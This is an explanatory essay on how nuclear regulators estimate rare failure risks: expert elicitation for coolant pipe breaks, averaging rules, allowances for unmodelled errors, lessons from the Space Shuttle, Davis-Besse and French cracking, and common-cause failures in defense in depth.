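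Most of the questions were about ratios, because people generally judge "five times as likely" better than "one in three million". For each ratio, panelists gave a middle value and a range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value was above the range and a 5 percent chance that it was below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base case is one break in ten million years, uncertain by a factor of three either way. A panelist thinks another pipe is six times as likely to break, uncertain by a factor of six. The new estimate is six breaks in ten million years. If the two errors are independent, its uncertainty is a factor of about eight, since the squares of the factors' logarithms add.

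The analysts added up each panelist's estimates for all the pipes and components that the panelist considered important. Panelists had to cover at least 80 percent of the total frequency and say how much they had left out. If a panelist's list covered 85 percent, the analysts multiplied the sum by 1.18.

Each panelist also spent a day with a team of interviewers and had to give reasons for their numbers. Tregoning said the interviewers found inconsistencies between numbers and reasons in every session, and sent the panelists back to fix them. At a final meeting, the staff showed everyone the results without names and discussed any arguments that only one person had raised. Panelists could then revise their answers.

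### What the panel estimated

These are the group's estimates for pressurized-water reactors at 25 years of age, after a correction for overconfidence:

| Opening at least this wide | Median, per million reactor-years | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ inch | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 1⅝ inches | 140 | 640 | 2,400 |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
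| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The last row is for the complete severing of a main coolant pipe. Even its 95th percentile is below one in ten million. The estimated frequency of breaks of 7 inches or more is about five times as high in boiling-water reactors, mainly because of their history of stress corrosion cracking.

The 95th percentile drops to the staff's criterion of ten per million at a break size of roughly 6 inches for pressurized-water reactors and 13 inches for boiling-water reactors. The staff set the transition break size from ranges that begin at these values.

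Only the first row can be compared with operating experience. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean estimate for small breaks was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, compared with an observed rate of 5.5 in 10,000. For pressurized-water reactors, the panel's mean was about twice the observed rate. Most of the small breaks observed in those reactors were ruptures of steam generator tubes, and the panel's estimate for these was nearly right. Its estimate for the other small breaks was five times the observed rate because it expected more stress corrosion cracking.

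This is a weak test because the panelists knew the record when they answered. It also covers only the top of the table, and the mean at the bottom is 250,000 times smaller. The panelists agreed on what causes breaks, but their estimates diverged more as the breaks got larger. The 95 percent confidence intervals that express their disagreement span up to a factor of 1,000.

Apostolakis, who chaired the November meeting, wondered how far to trust estimated frequencies that seemed to change every few years. Tregoning answered that this was only the third major evaluation. The first, in 1975, had fewer than 200 reactor-years to draw on and took most of its data from oil and gas pipelines. The second, in 1999, multiplied the observed rate of leaks by an assumed chance that a leaking pipe would break.

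The panel's estimates for medium-sized breaks were about 20 times the 1999 estimates for pressurized-water reactors and four times those for boiling-water reactors. For large breaks, the two studies agreed within a factor of three. The NRC report calls this agreement somewhat surprising, given how different the methods were. The advisers pointed out that the panelists had read the 1999 study, which would make the agreement less surprising.

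All of these figures describe an average plant. Many panelists thought that a very poor safety culture could raise the frequency of breaks by a factor of 100 or more. But they expected the industry's average to stay about the same, so the analysts made no adjustment. Richard Denning, one of the advisers, called this a big mistake, because the worst plants can dominate the total risk. If one reactor in a fleet of 100 were 100 times as likely to have a break as each of the others, it would account for about half of all the breaks expected.

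### Correcting for overconfidence

People who give a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time usually make it too narrow, and the panelists did too. During training, they and some of the interviewers gave such ranges in answer to questions about the health and number of older American men. The staff knew the right answers, and 206 of the 299 ranges, or 69 percent, contained them.

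They did better on ratios (71 to 72 percent) than on rates of disease (61 percent). The authors took this as support for asking about ratios, but the ratio questions came later, when people had had some practice. Tregoning told the advisers that in other research, ranges meant to be right 90 percent of the time were right about half the time (30 to 70 percent, depending on the questions).

The authors made a limited correction. For each break size, they calculated the typical width of the panelists' ranges and widened any narrower range to match. They left the other ranges and everyone's middle values unchanged. This raised the group's estimates by about a factor of two for boiling-water reactors and by up to a factor of three for pressurized-water reactors.

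Denning asked why they had not widened every expert's range, since nearly everyone is overconfident. Tregoning said they had tried treating all the 90 percent ranges as 50 percent ranges, but the results were nonsensical, with mean frequencies for the largest breaks as high as perhaps ten a year. Graham Wallis said they had thrown out the answers they didn't like.

If a range covers 50 percent of the probability instead of 90, the width σ of the lognormal curve must be 2.44 times as large. In a rough calculation for the largest break in the table, this raises σ from about 2.6 to 6.2 and the mean to about one break every three years, which the operating record rules out.

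The corrected 95th percentile is much more plausible. It rises to about 3.5 in 100,000, which is well within what the operating record allows but above the staff's criterion. This figure overstates the effect because the published ranges already include the milder correction. Applying the same correction to a 95th percentile a third as high gives only about two in a million. Rejecting the corrected means was therefore right, but fully correcting the percentiles was not obviously absurd and could have affected the rule.

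The outside reviewers, a decision analyst and a statistician, approved of the limited correction and thought the alternatives too severe. One adviser still suspected that the true uncertainty was larger than the spread of the answers, because the panelists had talked to each other and read the same studies. Peter Ford, another adviser, objected that nearly all the panelists were mechanical engineers, though water chemistry strongly affects cracking. Tregoning replied that the pool of specialists was small and that the panel had discussed the chemistry.

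### How the averaging rule can decide the outcome

Suppose three experts estimate the frequency of a failure at one in ten million, one in a million and one in 10,000 per year. Their arithmetic mean, the sum divided by three, is about 3 in 100,000. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is about 2 in a million. Only the geometric mean is below a limit of one in 100,000 per year.

Tregoning, Abramson and Scott used the geometric mean for their main results. They also tried the arithmetic mean and a *mixture*, which combines the panelists' whole uncertainty curves with equal weight. A mixture always has the same mean as the arithmetic method.

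The alternatives usually raised the group's estimates by less than a factor of ten. They made a bigger difference for the two largest break sizes in pressurized-water reactors and for some middle sizes in boiling-water reactors. In those cases, according to Tregoning, one or two panelists had given much higher estimates than the rest.

The argument for using the geometric mean was that it represented the center of the group's opinion. It was close to the panel's median, and no single high estimate could dominate it. Some panelists also strongly favored it. When Tregoning repeated the argument in 2007, Apostolakis objected that it was "really a tautology" to praise the geometric mean for being near the median (NRC).

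In 2004, Ford asked what would happen if the outlier was right. Abramson answered, "Correctness is not one of our objectives here in this sense," since nobody knew the truth and the aim was to report what the panel believed. Wallis thought the public would see it differently, because if two experts out of ten gave a much higher figure, a careful person would consider that those two might be right. Apostolakis noted that the NRC's large 1990 study of severe accidents had used mixtures. The outside reviewers could not agree on the best method.

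On safety limits, Wallis had the better argument. If a regulator has no reason to trust one expert more than another, the expected failure frequency is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean summarizes the panel's opinions and will usually be lower.

However, using the arithmetic mean allows one badly mistaken panelist to effectively veto a change. If one of nine panelists estimates the chance of failure at one in 10,000, the mean will be above one in 100,000, whatever the other eight think.

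Outliers can also distort the geometric mean, because very low estimates pull it down. If eight experts say one in 100,000 and the ninth, relying on a crack model, says one in ten trillion, the geometric mean falls to 1.3 in a million, while the arithmetic mean falls only to 8.9 in a million.

The NRC report does not recommend any one set of estimates for all purposes. It tells users to consider what they need the numbers for, and says that the staff looked at all the results when they chose the transition break size. That probably explains why the staff's ranges extended well above the 6 and 13 inches that the main results imply.

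Thomas Kress, another adviser, thought none of this mattered much for the pipe-break rule. He believed the limits on added risk would protect the public even if the staff had pulled the break size "out of the air". He was more worried that people would use the frequencies elsewhere, for example to plan inspections, without allowing for the uncertainty. William Shack reminded him that applying the limits on added risk also requires a break frequency.

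### The earthquake dispute

The NRC had already faced a similar argument about earthquakes. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are rare and their causes are poorly understood, so estimates of how hard the ground might shake at a reactor depend heavily on judgment. In the 1980s, two groups made such estimates for largely the same sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, questioned experts individually. The Electric Power Research Institute, working for reactor owners, used six teams of earth scientists, and each team tried to reach a consensus.

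The medians of the two studies were fairly close, but Livermore's means were often much higher. One of its five ground-motion experts had chosen a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others' models, and at many sites this model largely determined the mean. Livermore later questioned its experts again, and the revised means it published in 1994 were much lower.

The NRC needed a number that depended less on which study an applicant used. In 1997 its Regulatory Guide 1.165 set a reference probability for new plants. They should be designed for a ground motion with a median probability of one in 100,000 per year of being exceeded. The figure came from existing plants of recent design, about half of which had a probability that low or lower.

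Using the median made the two studies easier to reconcile because it gave less weight to the possibility that the pessimistic expert was right. As long as the NRC compared medians with medians, this was a consistent way to make new plants about as safe as existing ones. Treating the median as the expected frequency of dangerous shaking would have been misleading, because the mean was higher. In 2007 the agency issued Regulatory Guide 1.208, which uses mean hazard estimates.

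The dispute also led the NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which developed a new procedure. Apostolakis was a member. In its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee concluded that many of the problems with such studies came from how people ran them rather than from the science.

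SSHAC described four levels of study, ranging from one analyst reviewing the literature to a panel of experts meeting in a series of workshops to hear the evidence and challenge each other's models. As well as defending their own views, the experts must try to represent the full range of interpretations that well-informed specialists would consider reasonable, and how much support each deserves. An expert with an extreme model has to explain it to people who may find a flaw in it or be persuaded by it.

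The pipe-break study borrowed from this procedure but left out the attempt at consensus. In 2004 Apostolakis asked why, saying that experts often disagree because they know different things and that workshops can fix that. Tregoning replied that the staff had interviewed people separately so that the group would not suppress their uncertainty. Apostolakis also asked why the panelists had not tried to judge what the wider community of specialists thought. Abramson thought it was hard enough for them to give their own views.

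Discussion can clear up misunderstandings among experts, but it can also make them agree for bad reasons. A regulator can get some of the benefit of both discussion and independent estimates by recording each expert's estimate before and after the discussion. Neither method can show whether the final number is right.

### Tests with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure how well experts estimate before relying on them. The experts answer the questions of interest and also *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give each answer as a range, and they score well if their ranges are narrow enough to be informative and contain the truth about as often as they said it would. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts with better scores.

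Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 such studies. They set performance weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone in these tests.

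Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 seed questions in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They found that experts differed far too much for luck to explain. Of the ways they compared to get a single best guess from a group, averaging the experts' medians was the worst. Combining the experts' whole uncertainty curves improved the predictions by 46 percent with equal weights and by 65 percent with performance weights.

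Most of the improvement therefore came from using a mixture, which the pipe-break study did not do for its main results. This is only indirect evidence against the geometric mean, because Cooke and colleagues compared mixtures with an ordinary average of medians.

The pipe-break study gave every panelist equal weight. Shack asked whether that applied "even if they were wrong". Tregoning said yes, because there was no real way to know who was right. The panelists' answers to the training questions could not have shown this, since the questions were about health statistics, not pipes. Seed questions about recent crack inspections would have been more useful.

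Even good seed questions would not have shown how accurate the estimates at the bottom of the table were. Seed questions need known answers, so they have to be about things that happen often enough to be counted. An expert who is good at predicting how many cracks inspectors will find may not be good at predicting how often a cracked pipe breaks in two.

Scores on small sets of questions also depend heavily on chance. Someone whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of missing no more than one question out of ten, and so of looking well calibrated. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the top 5 percent of an expert's distribution is accurate, and that part can contribute much of the mean when the distribution is very skewed.

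### The 2025 recheck

The NRC had the panel's work checked when it revived the pipe-break rule. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) recalculated the more important base cases with a newer fracture model, then made separate estimates from operating experience between 2005 and mid-2024.

Simulations of a 30-inch main coolant pipe produced no breaks of any size, even with the unusually high stresses of a weld that had leaked at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2000. The researchers could therefore give only an upper bound on the frequency, and that bound depends on how many simulations they ran. For a 10-inch surge line, a few simulations produced breaks that leak detection had not prevented. The first, a small one, came after about 35 years, and larger ones came after about 75. Overall,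 the frequencies were within or below the range of the original base cases.

This is reassuring about stress corrosion cracking, which the older models handled poorly. But the original base cases differed so much that it was not hard to fall within their range.

For openings of about 7 inches or more, the operating data gave new frequencies at least ten times lower than the panel's. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the drop to better water chemistry, more inspections, more resistant materials and treatments that reduce stress in the welds. Many of the original panelists had predicted that owners would bring stress corrosion cracking in pressurized-water reactors under control within about 15 years, but they still expected the frequency of large breaks to roughly double as these reactors aged from 25 to 40 years. If the new frequencies are right, they were too pessimistic about aging.

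However, the recheck is only partly independent. Bengt Lydell, one of its authors, sat on the original panel, and the other four worked for the same company as another panelist. More importantly, the recheck used the panel's own estimates. There were still no large breaks to count, so the researchers counted cracks and leaks and multiplied their rate by the chance that such a flaw becomes a break. They calculated that chance by dividing the geometric mean of the original panelists' break frequency estimates by the older rate of flaws.

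Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel estimated one break in ten million years and the old rate of flaws was one in 1,000. The chance that a flaw becomes a break is then one in 10,000. If flaws are now ten times rarer, the new break frequency is one in 100 million years. The data show that flaws have become rarer, but the chance that a flaw becomes a break still comes from the panel's estimate. If that estimate was 100 times too low, the new one is also 100 times too low.

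## How much risk lies outside the model?

A 95th percentile allows for the doubt that experts express about their own estimates, but not for *unmodelled failures*, which the estimate leaves out or covers with wrong assumptions. If a whole panel overlooks one kind of corrosion, both the median and the 95th percentile of its answers will be too low.

### Adding the chance of error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why this matters most for very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument could have a hidden flaw, so the full probability is a sum:

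P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the report's argument is sound. The first term of the sum is the report's own risk estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second, the *error term*, is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose a model puts the frequency of a failure at one in a million per year. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case the failure has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year:

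0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times the model's figure, and about 91 percent of it comes from the error term. If better data lowered the model's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be one in 100,000. Reducing it much further would require making an error less likely or less harmful.

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate roughly how often arguments are wrong. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. A reactor safety analysis gets more checking than an average paper, but it is also much longer, so it has more places for an error.

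One of their examples is a safety report on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Using an argument of about 30 steps, the report put the risk that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the estimated risk.

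The report mistakenly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. Two researchers noticed the mistake after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A safety argument can therefore be wrong without the danger being real, so the formula's error term needs both the probability that the argument is wrong and the probability of disaster if it is.

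### The Space Shuttle

NASA kept estimating the Shuttle's risk for almost 30 years, so it is possible to compare early estimates with what engineers learned later. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, managers put the chance of a fatal accident at one in 100,000, according to Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list more formal estimates:

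| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after the Columbia accident |
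| 2011, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 | NASA's latest model, applied to the 1981 Shuttle |

The last figure comes from a reconstruction described in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). The reconstruction is also a model, and NASA had revised it with knowledge of both accidents, so it could overstate the original risk. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

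The 1983 estimate was within a factor of three of the reconstructed risk, although program manager John Shannon said in a news story reposted on collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. The much lower 1982 estimate was based on engineering judgment alone.

The early successes were also weak evidence of safety. Even at a risk of one in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had a 12 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did before Challenger broke up on the 25th. Hamlin found that the risk had hardly fallen over those flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes. Engineers already knew that the seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but NASA underestimated both dangers. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris hit the orbiter, and the reconstructed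 risk rose by about 80 percent.

Benjamin and colleagues, whose work NASA funded, used this history to propose a safety margin. They estimated that the true risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so the unmodelled risk was about four times the modelled risk. They suggest the same ratio for new systems that use new technology and are developed under significant time pressure, in organizations that care at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety. The ratio falls to about one for familiar technology with little time pressure and to zero after 125 flights if the risk has leveled off, but can reach nine for a rushed program with little regard for safety.

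NASA's threshold for the risk of losing the crew on its first two Artemis Moon landings is one in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. If the risk outside the model is four times the calculated risk, the calculated risk would have to be no more than one in 150 to meet that threshold. NASA preferred not to give a number for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. In *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, a NASA official named Honeycutt explains that there was too little data, and suggests only that the chance of the mission not going as planned was probably between one in 50 and one in two.

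### Unexpected cracks in France

From late 2021, EDF found stress corrosion where engineers had not expected it. Inspectors at the Civaux plant were using ultrasound to look for cracks caused by temperature changes, but laboratory tests on pipe sections that EDF cut out showed stress corrosion instead. According to *Stress Corrosion Cracking Affecting Some French Reactors* (Dubois, 2023), the pipe layout, the type of steel and the water chemistry had all suggested that it would not occur there. Reactors of this general type had recorded only about 150 such cases in these steels since 1983, mostly in enclosed spots.

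By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimeters deep, according to *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, Simon's (2024) report for the French nuclear regulator, ASN. Conservative calculations showed that a crack could threaten a pipe once it was 5 to 7 millimeters deep. The worst crack, at the Penly plant, was 23 millimeters deep in a 27-millimeter wall, on a line that EDF had thought was not susceptible. Builders had repaired that weld twice during construction. Simon still described the root cause as very difficult to understand.

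The cracks also cast doubt on how much time inspectors have to find them. Weaver and colleagues give a maximum growth rate of about one millimeter every three years. Dubois reports that ASN told EDF to assume one millimeter per year for most cracks, and three for cracks deeper than 5 millimeters in repaired welds. At the higher rate, a 5-millimeter crack would grow through a 27-millimeter wall in just over seven years, less than the usual ten years between inspections. ASN's rates are cautious assumptions, not measurements, and it chose them because EDF's models could not establish a reliable maximum.

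No pipe broke, and preliminary inspections of the surge lines and parts of the main coolant pipes found no stress corrosion. The French experience is therefore good evidence that experts can be wrong about where pipes will crack, but much weaker evidence about how often such mistakes lead to large breaks.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a leaking nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle came loose. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through the lid's carbon steel, normally 165 millimeters thick, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* describes how only a thin stainless steel lining held back the full pressure of the reactor. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of Congress, called the incident the industry's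 most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the plant's problems had added six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the discovery, 60 times the annual benchmark of one in 10,000. The hole in the lid accounted for only part of that increase, because the estimate also included design problems with the high-pressure pumps and a sump that debris could have clogged.

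The NRC said in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that this type of damage was unforeseen. But during a refueling outage in 2000, the NRC's own inspector at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the lid. A US Department of Energy review, *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes these warning signs as less obvious than the ones before the two Shuttle accidents.

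Leak-before-break relies on a leak to warn operators about a crack, but at Davis-Besse the leak itself caused the damage. Such damage is unlikely in the main coolant pipes that Weaver and colleagues describe, because those pipes are stainless steel, which resisted the acid even in the Davis-Besse lid.

### Counting core melts

A broader test is to compare the predicted frequency of core melts with the number that have happened. The 1975 study that first estimated the overall risk of a US reactor put the frequency at one in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues compared this with the world's 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, and the answer depends on what counts:

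| What counts | Number | Observed rate | Observed ÷ predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Reactors that melted | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents from causes the study had considered | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Accidents in about the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it. That makes sense for testing whether the prediction was wrong, since the three meltdowns there were not independent. But core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so the total of five, which counts each meltdown separately, is better for comparison with the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000.

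The third row leaves out Three Mile Island because the 1975 study did not cover poor control-room instruments, and Chernobyl because the operators' actions were outside the scope of risk models at the time. With both excluded, the study did well on the accidents it covered. But a regulator needs to know the total risk, which includes the unmodelled accidents that this count leaves out. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk.

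The record suggests that the study underestimated the risk, probably by less than a factor of ten, but three accidents are too few to be sure. If the prediction had been right for every reactor, there would have been a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents by 2012. No more power reactors have melted down since then, and at 20,000 reactor-years the chance rises to 8 percent. The prediction was also for American plants, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

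### What each allowance covers

Regulators have four main ways to allow for errors in a model:

| Allowance | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High percentile | Doubt that the experts expressed | Anything they all left out or got wrong |
| Multiplier | Typical past underestimates for similar systems | Errors that do not shrink along with the estimate |
| Physical margin | Heavier loads or weaker materials than expected | Damage that destroys the margin |
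| Retained ability to cope | Errors in how often the failure happens | Causes that also disable the equipment for coping |

Using a multiplier assumes that unmodelled risk is proportional to modelled risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many safety improvements reduce both. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They concede that a narrow fix would not reduce both kinds of risk.

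When estimates are very low, it matters a great deal whether risk outside the model is assumed to multiply the estimate or add a fixed amount to it. The gap between one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and one in 5,000 can be treated as a factor of four or as an extra 150 melts per million reactor-years. For a new plant with an estimate of one melt per million reactor-years, multiplying gives a total of four per million and adding gives 151. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because designers learned from the accidents, but we can't tell where from a multiplier based on rockets and older reactors.

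Physical margins can cover dangers that nobody has identified, as the 1974 cooling rule did with crumbling fuel. But a margin can itself be lost, as at Davis-Besse, where the acid removed steel from a lid that had far more than it needed to hold the pressure.

The NRC also added a margin of this kind when it raised the transition break size to the size of the largest attached pipe. The French cracks were in attached pipes 10 to 12 inches across, so under a rule like the American proposal, owners would still have to analyze breaks in such pipes conservatively.

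Emergency cooling protects equally well against a pipe break whether or not the model predicted it, unless the cause of the break also damages the cooling system. In the worked example, the failure happens 1.1 times in 100,000 years once the error term is included. If that failure is a pipe break, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, core damage happens about once in ten million years.

In the case of the French cracks, equipment designed for one accident appears to have been adequate for another that nobody had planned for, though only calculations support this. In an accident, cold emergency water could have broken several cracked pipes at once. According to Dubois, several small breaks in those pipes could be worse for the core than the single large break in the usual safety analysis. EDF and IRSN, the public institute where Dubois worked, each calculated the consequences and found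 that the core would still be cooled. They used realistic assumptions and assumed that no other equipment would fail, and Dubois says the result cannot replace a proper safety demonstration.

For its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for large breaks that its earlier studies had missed or underestimated. Its review included breaks caused by badly tightened bolts on an access cover and by a failed reactor shutdown, which could rupture several weakened pipes at once. The agency found nothing that undermined the transition break size. If it missed something, the best protection is the plants' continued ability to cope with even the largest break.

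### Is the chance of error just another guess?

The formula needs two numbers that nobody can measure. If the chance of a serious error is between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and the chance of a failure given such an error is between one in ten and one in 1,000, the error term could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in ten million. A regulator could not set a precise threshold from a range that wide. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the chance of a failure given an error should be.

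They reply that even a doubtful correction matters. In one of their examples, the formula raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who is 90 percent sure that this approach is mistaken should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

For coolant pipes, the operating record makes the guess much less arbitrary. The 20,000 reactor-years without a severed main pipe practically rule out a frequency of one in 100. Suppose that if the pipe model is wrong, the true frequency is as high as the record's 95 percent bound of 1.5 in 10,000. The total frequency then stays below one in 100,000 as long as the chance of a serious model error is less than about one in 15. That limit on model error is far easier to defend than a claim of one break in a trillion years. But this argument holds only if the pipes and their operating conditions resemble those in the record,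 and a new design has no such record.

Independent arguments also help. If two arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. Its arguments were that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that dangerous ones without charge would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

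### Can allowances justify any rule?

A regulator who wants to keep a rule can nearly always find another allowance to add to the risk estimate. Suppose the median estimate for a failure is one in a million per year. Using the 95th percentile might raise it to ten in a million, and multiplying by five for unmodelled risks makes it 50. Adding ten more for model error gives 60 in a million, which is six times a threshold of one in 100,000.

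The formula can set a very strict limit, as Ord and colleagues found with their main test case, the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Because a disaster could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the error term had to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They could not find plausible numbers that met the limit without further argument, and called for more analysis.

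Critics objected that such reasoning could forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues answered that without any plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Likewise, a regulator who counts the unmodelled risks of removing a design rule should also count those of keeping it, such as wear on diesel generators that must start very quickly after the largest pipe break.

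Regulators can limit the stacking by deciding on the allowances before they see the estimate and linking each to one kind of error. In the example above, the multiplier and the addition for model error both cover unmodelled failures, so the regulator should use only one of them. The total would then be 50 or 20 in a million, which is still above the threshold either way, but the regulator could explain why.

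### Errors that make estimates too high

Estimates can also exaggerate a risk, as the pipe-break panel's did if the lower figures from Sallaberry and colleagues are right.

Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is very low, there is much more room for the truth to be above it than below. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be a tenth of a model's estimate or ten times the estimate. The average is then about five times the estimate. Possible errors in either direction therefore still raise the expected risk, although less so if the analysts started with pessimistic assumptions.

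Very high estimates can also discourage people from estimating risks. During the Apollo program, according to Jones, the predicted chance of another fatal accident was so high that managers ended the risk analysis to avoid alarming the public. NASA then designed the Shuttle without knowing how dangerous it would be.

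## Do layers of protection fail independently?

Structuralists and rationalists both rely on defense in depth, and both need the layers to fail independently. Structuralists expect each barrier to survive whatever destroyed the one before it. Rationalists calculate the benefit of an extra layer by multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure, which is correct only if one failure does not make another more likely.

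### The five levels

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) uses a list of five levels that an international advisory group published in 1996. The last column applies them to a pipe break:

| Level | Aim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent faults | Tough steel, good welds, regular inspection |
| 2 | Detect and control faults | Leak detection and a prompt shutdown |
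| 3 | Control the accidents in the design basis | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Containment and severe-accident procedures |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Evacuation |

Some regulators split the third level or use six, but they build on the same list.

The agency does not want a failure at one level to cause a failure at another. Designers can put systems in different places, use different kinds of equipment for the same job, and isolate systems so that a fault in one cannot spread. The agency accepts that complete independence may not be possible. Systems at several levels can depend on the same ventilation, cooling water and electricity, and the same staff maintain them.

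### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose two protections each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both fail once in 1,000 demands.

Engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor method*. The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is:

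βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. With β at one-tenth, the first term dominates:

| Protections | Chance that all fail, if independent | If a tenth of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
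| Four, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Adding a third protection of the same kind hardly helps. Making both protections ten times as reliable reduces the risk about tenfold, but would reduce it a hundredfold if they failed independently. The last row shows why nuclear software regulators do not let owners reach one in 10,000 that way.

The same problem affects the two protection systems at Britain's Sizewell B. Together they meet their target of one failure in ten million demands only if they fail independently. If the primary system failed once in 1,000 demands, as claimed, and 1 percent of those failures also disabled the secondary, both would fail about once in 100,000 demands, 100 times the target rate. The secondary system's simple hardware makes shared failures less likely, but it would be hard to show that they make up less than 1 percent of the primary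 system's failures.

### Where the values come from

Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers can estimate β from a checklist about a system's design and operation. American nuclear analysts use records instead. Idaho National Laboratory searches plants' event and equipment-failure reports for shared failures and uses the latest 15 years of data, according to its *CCF Parameter Estimates*.

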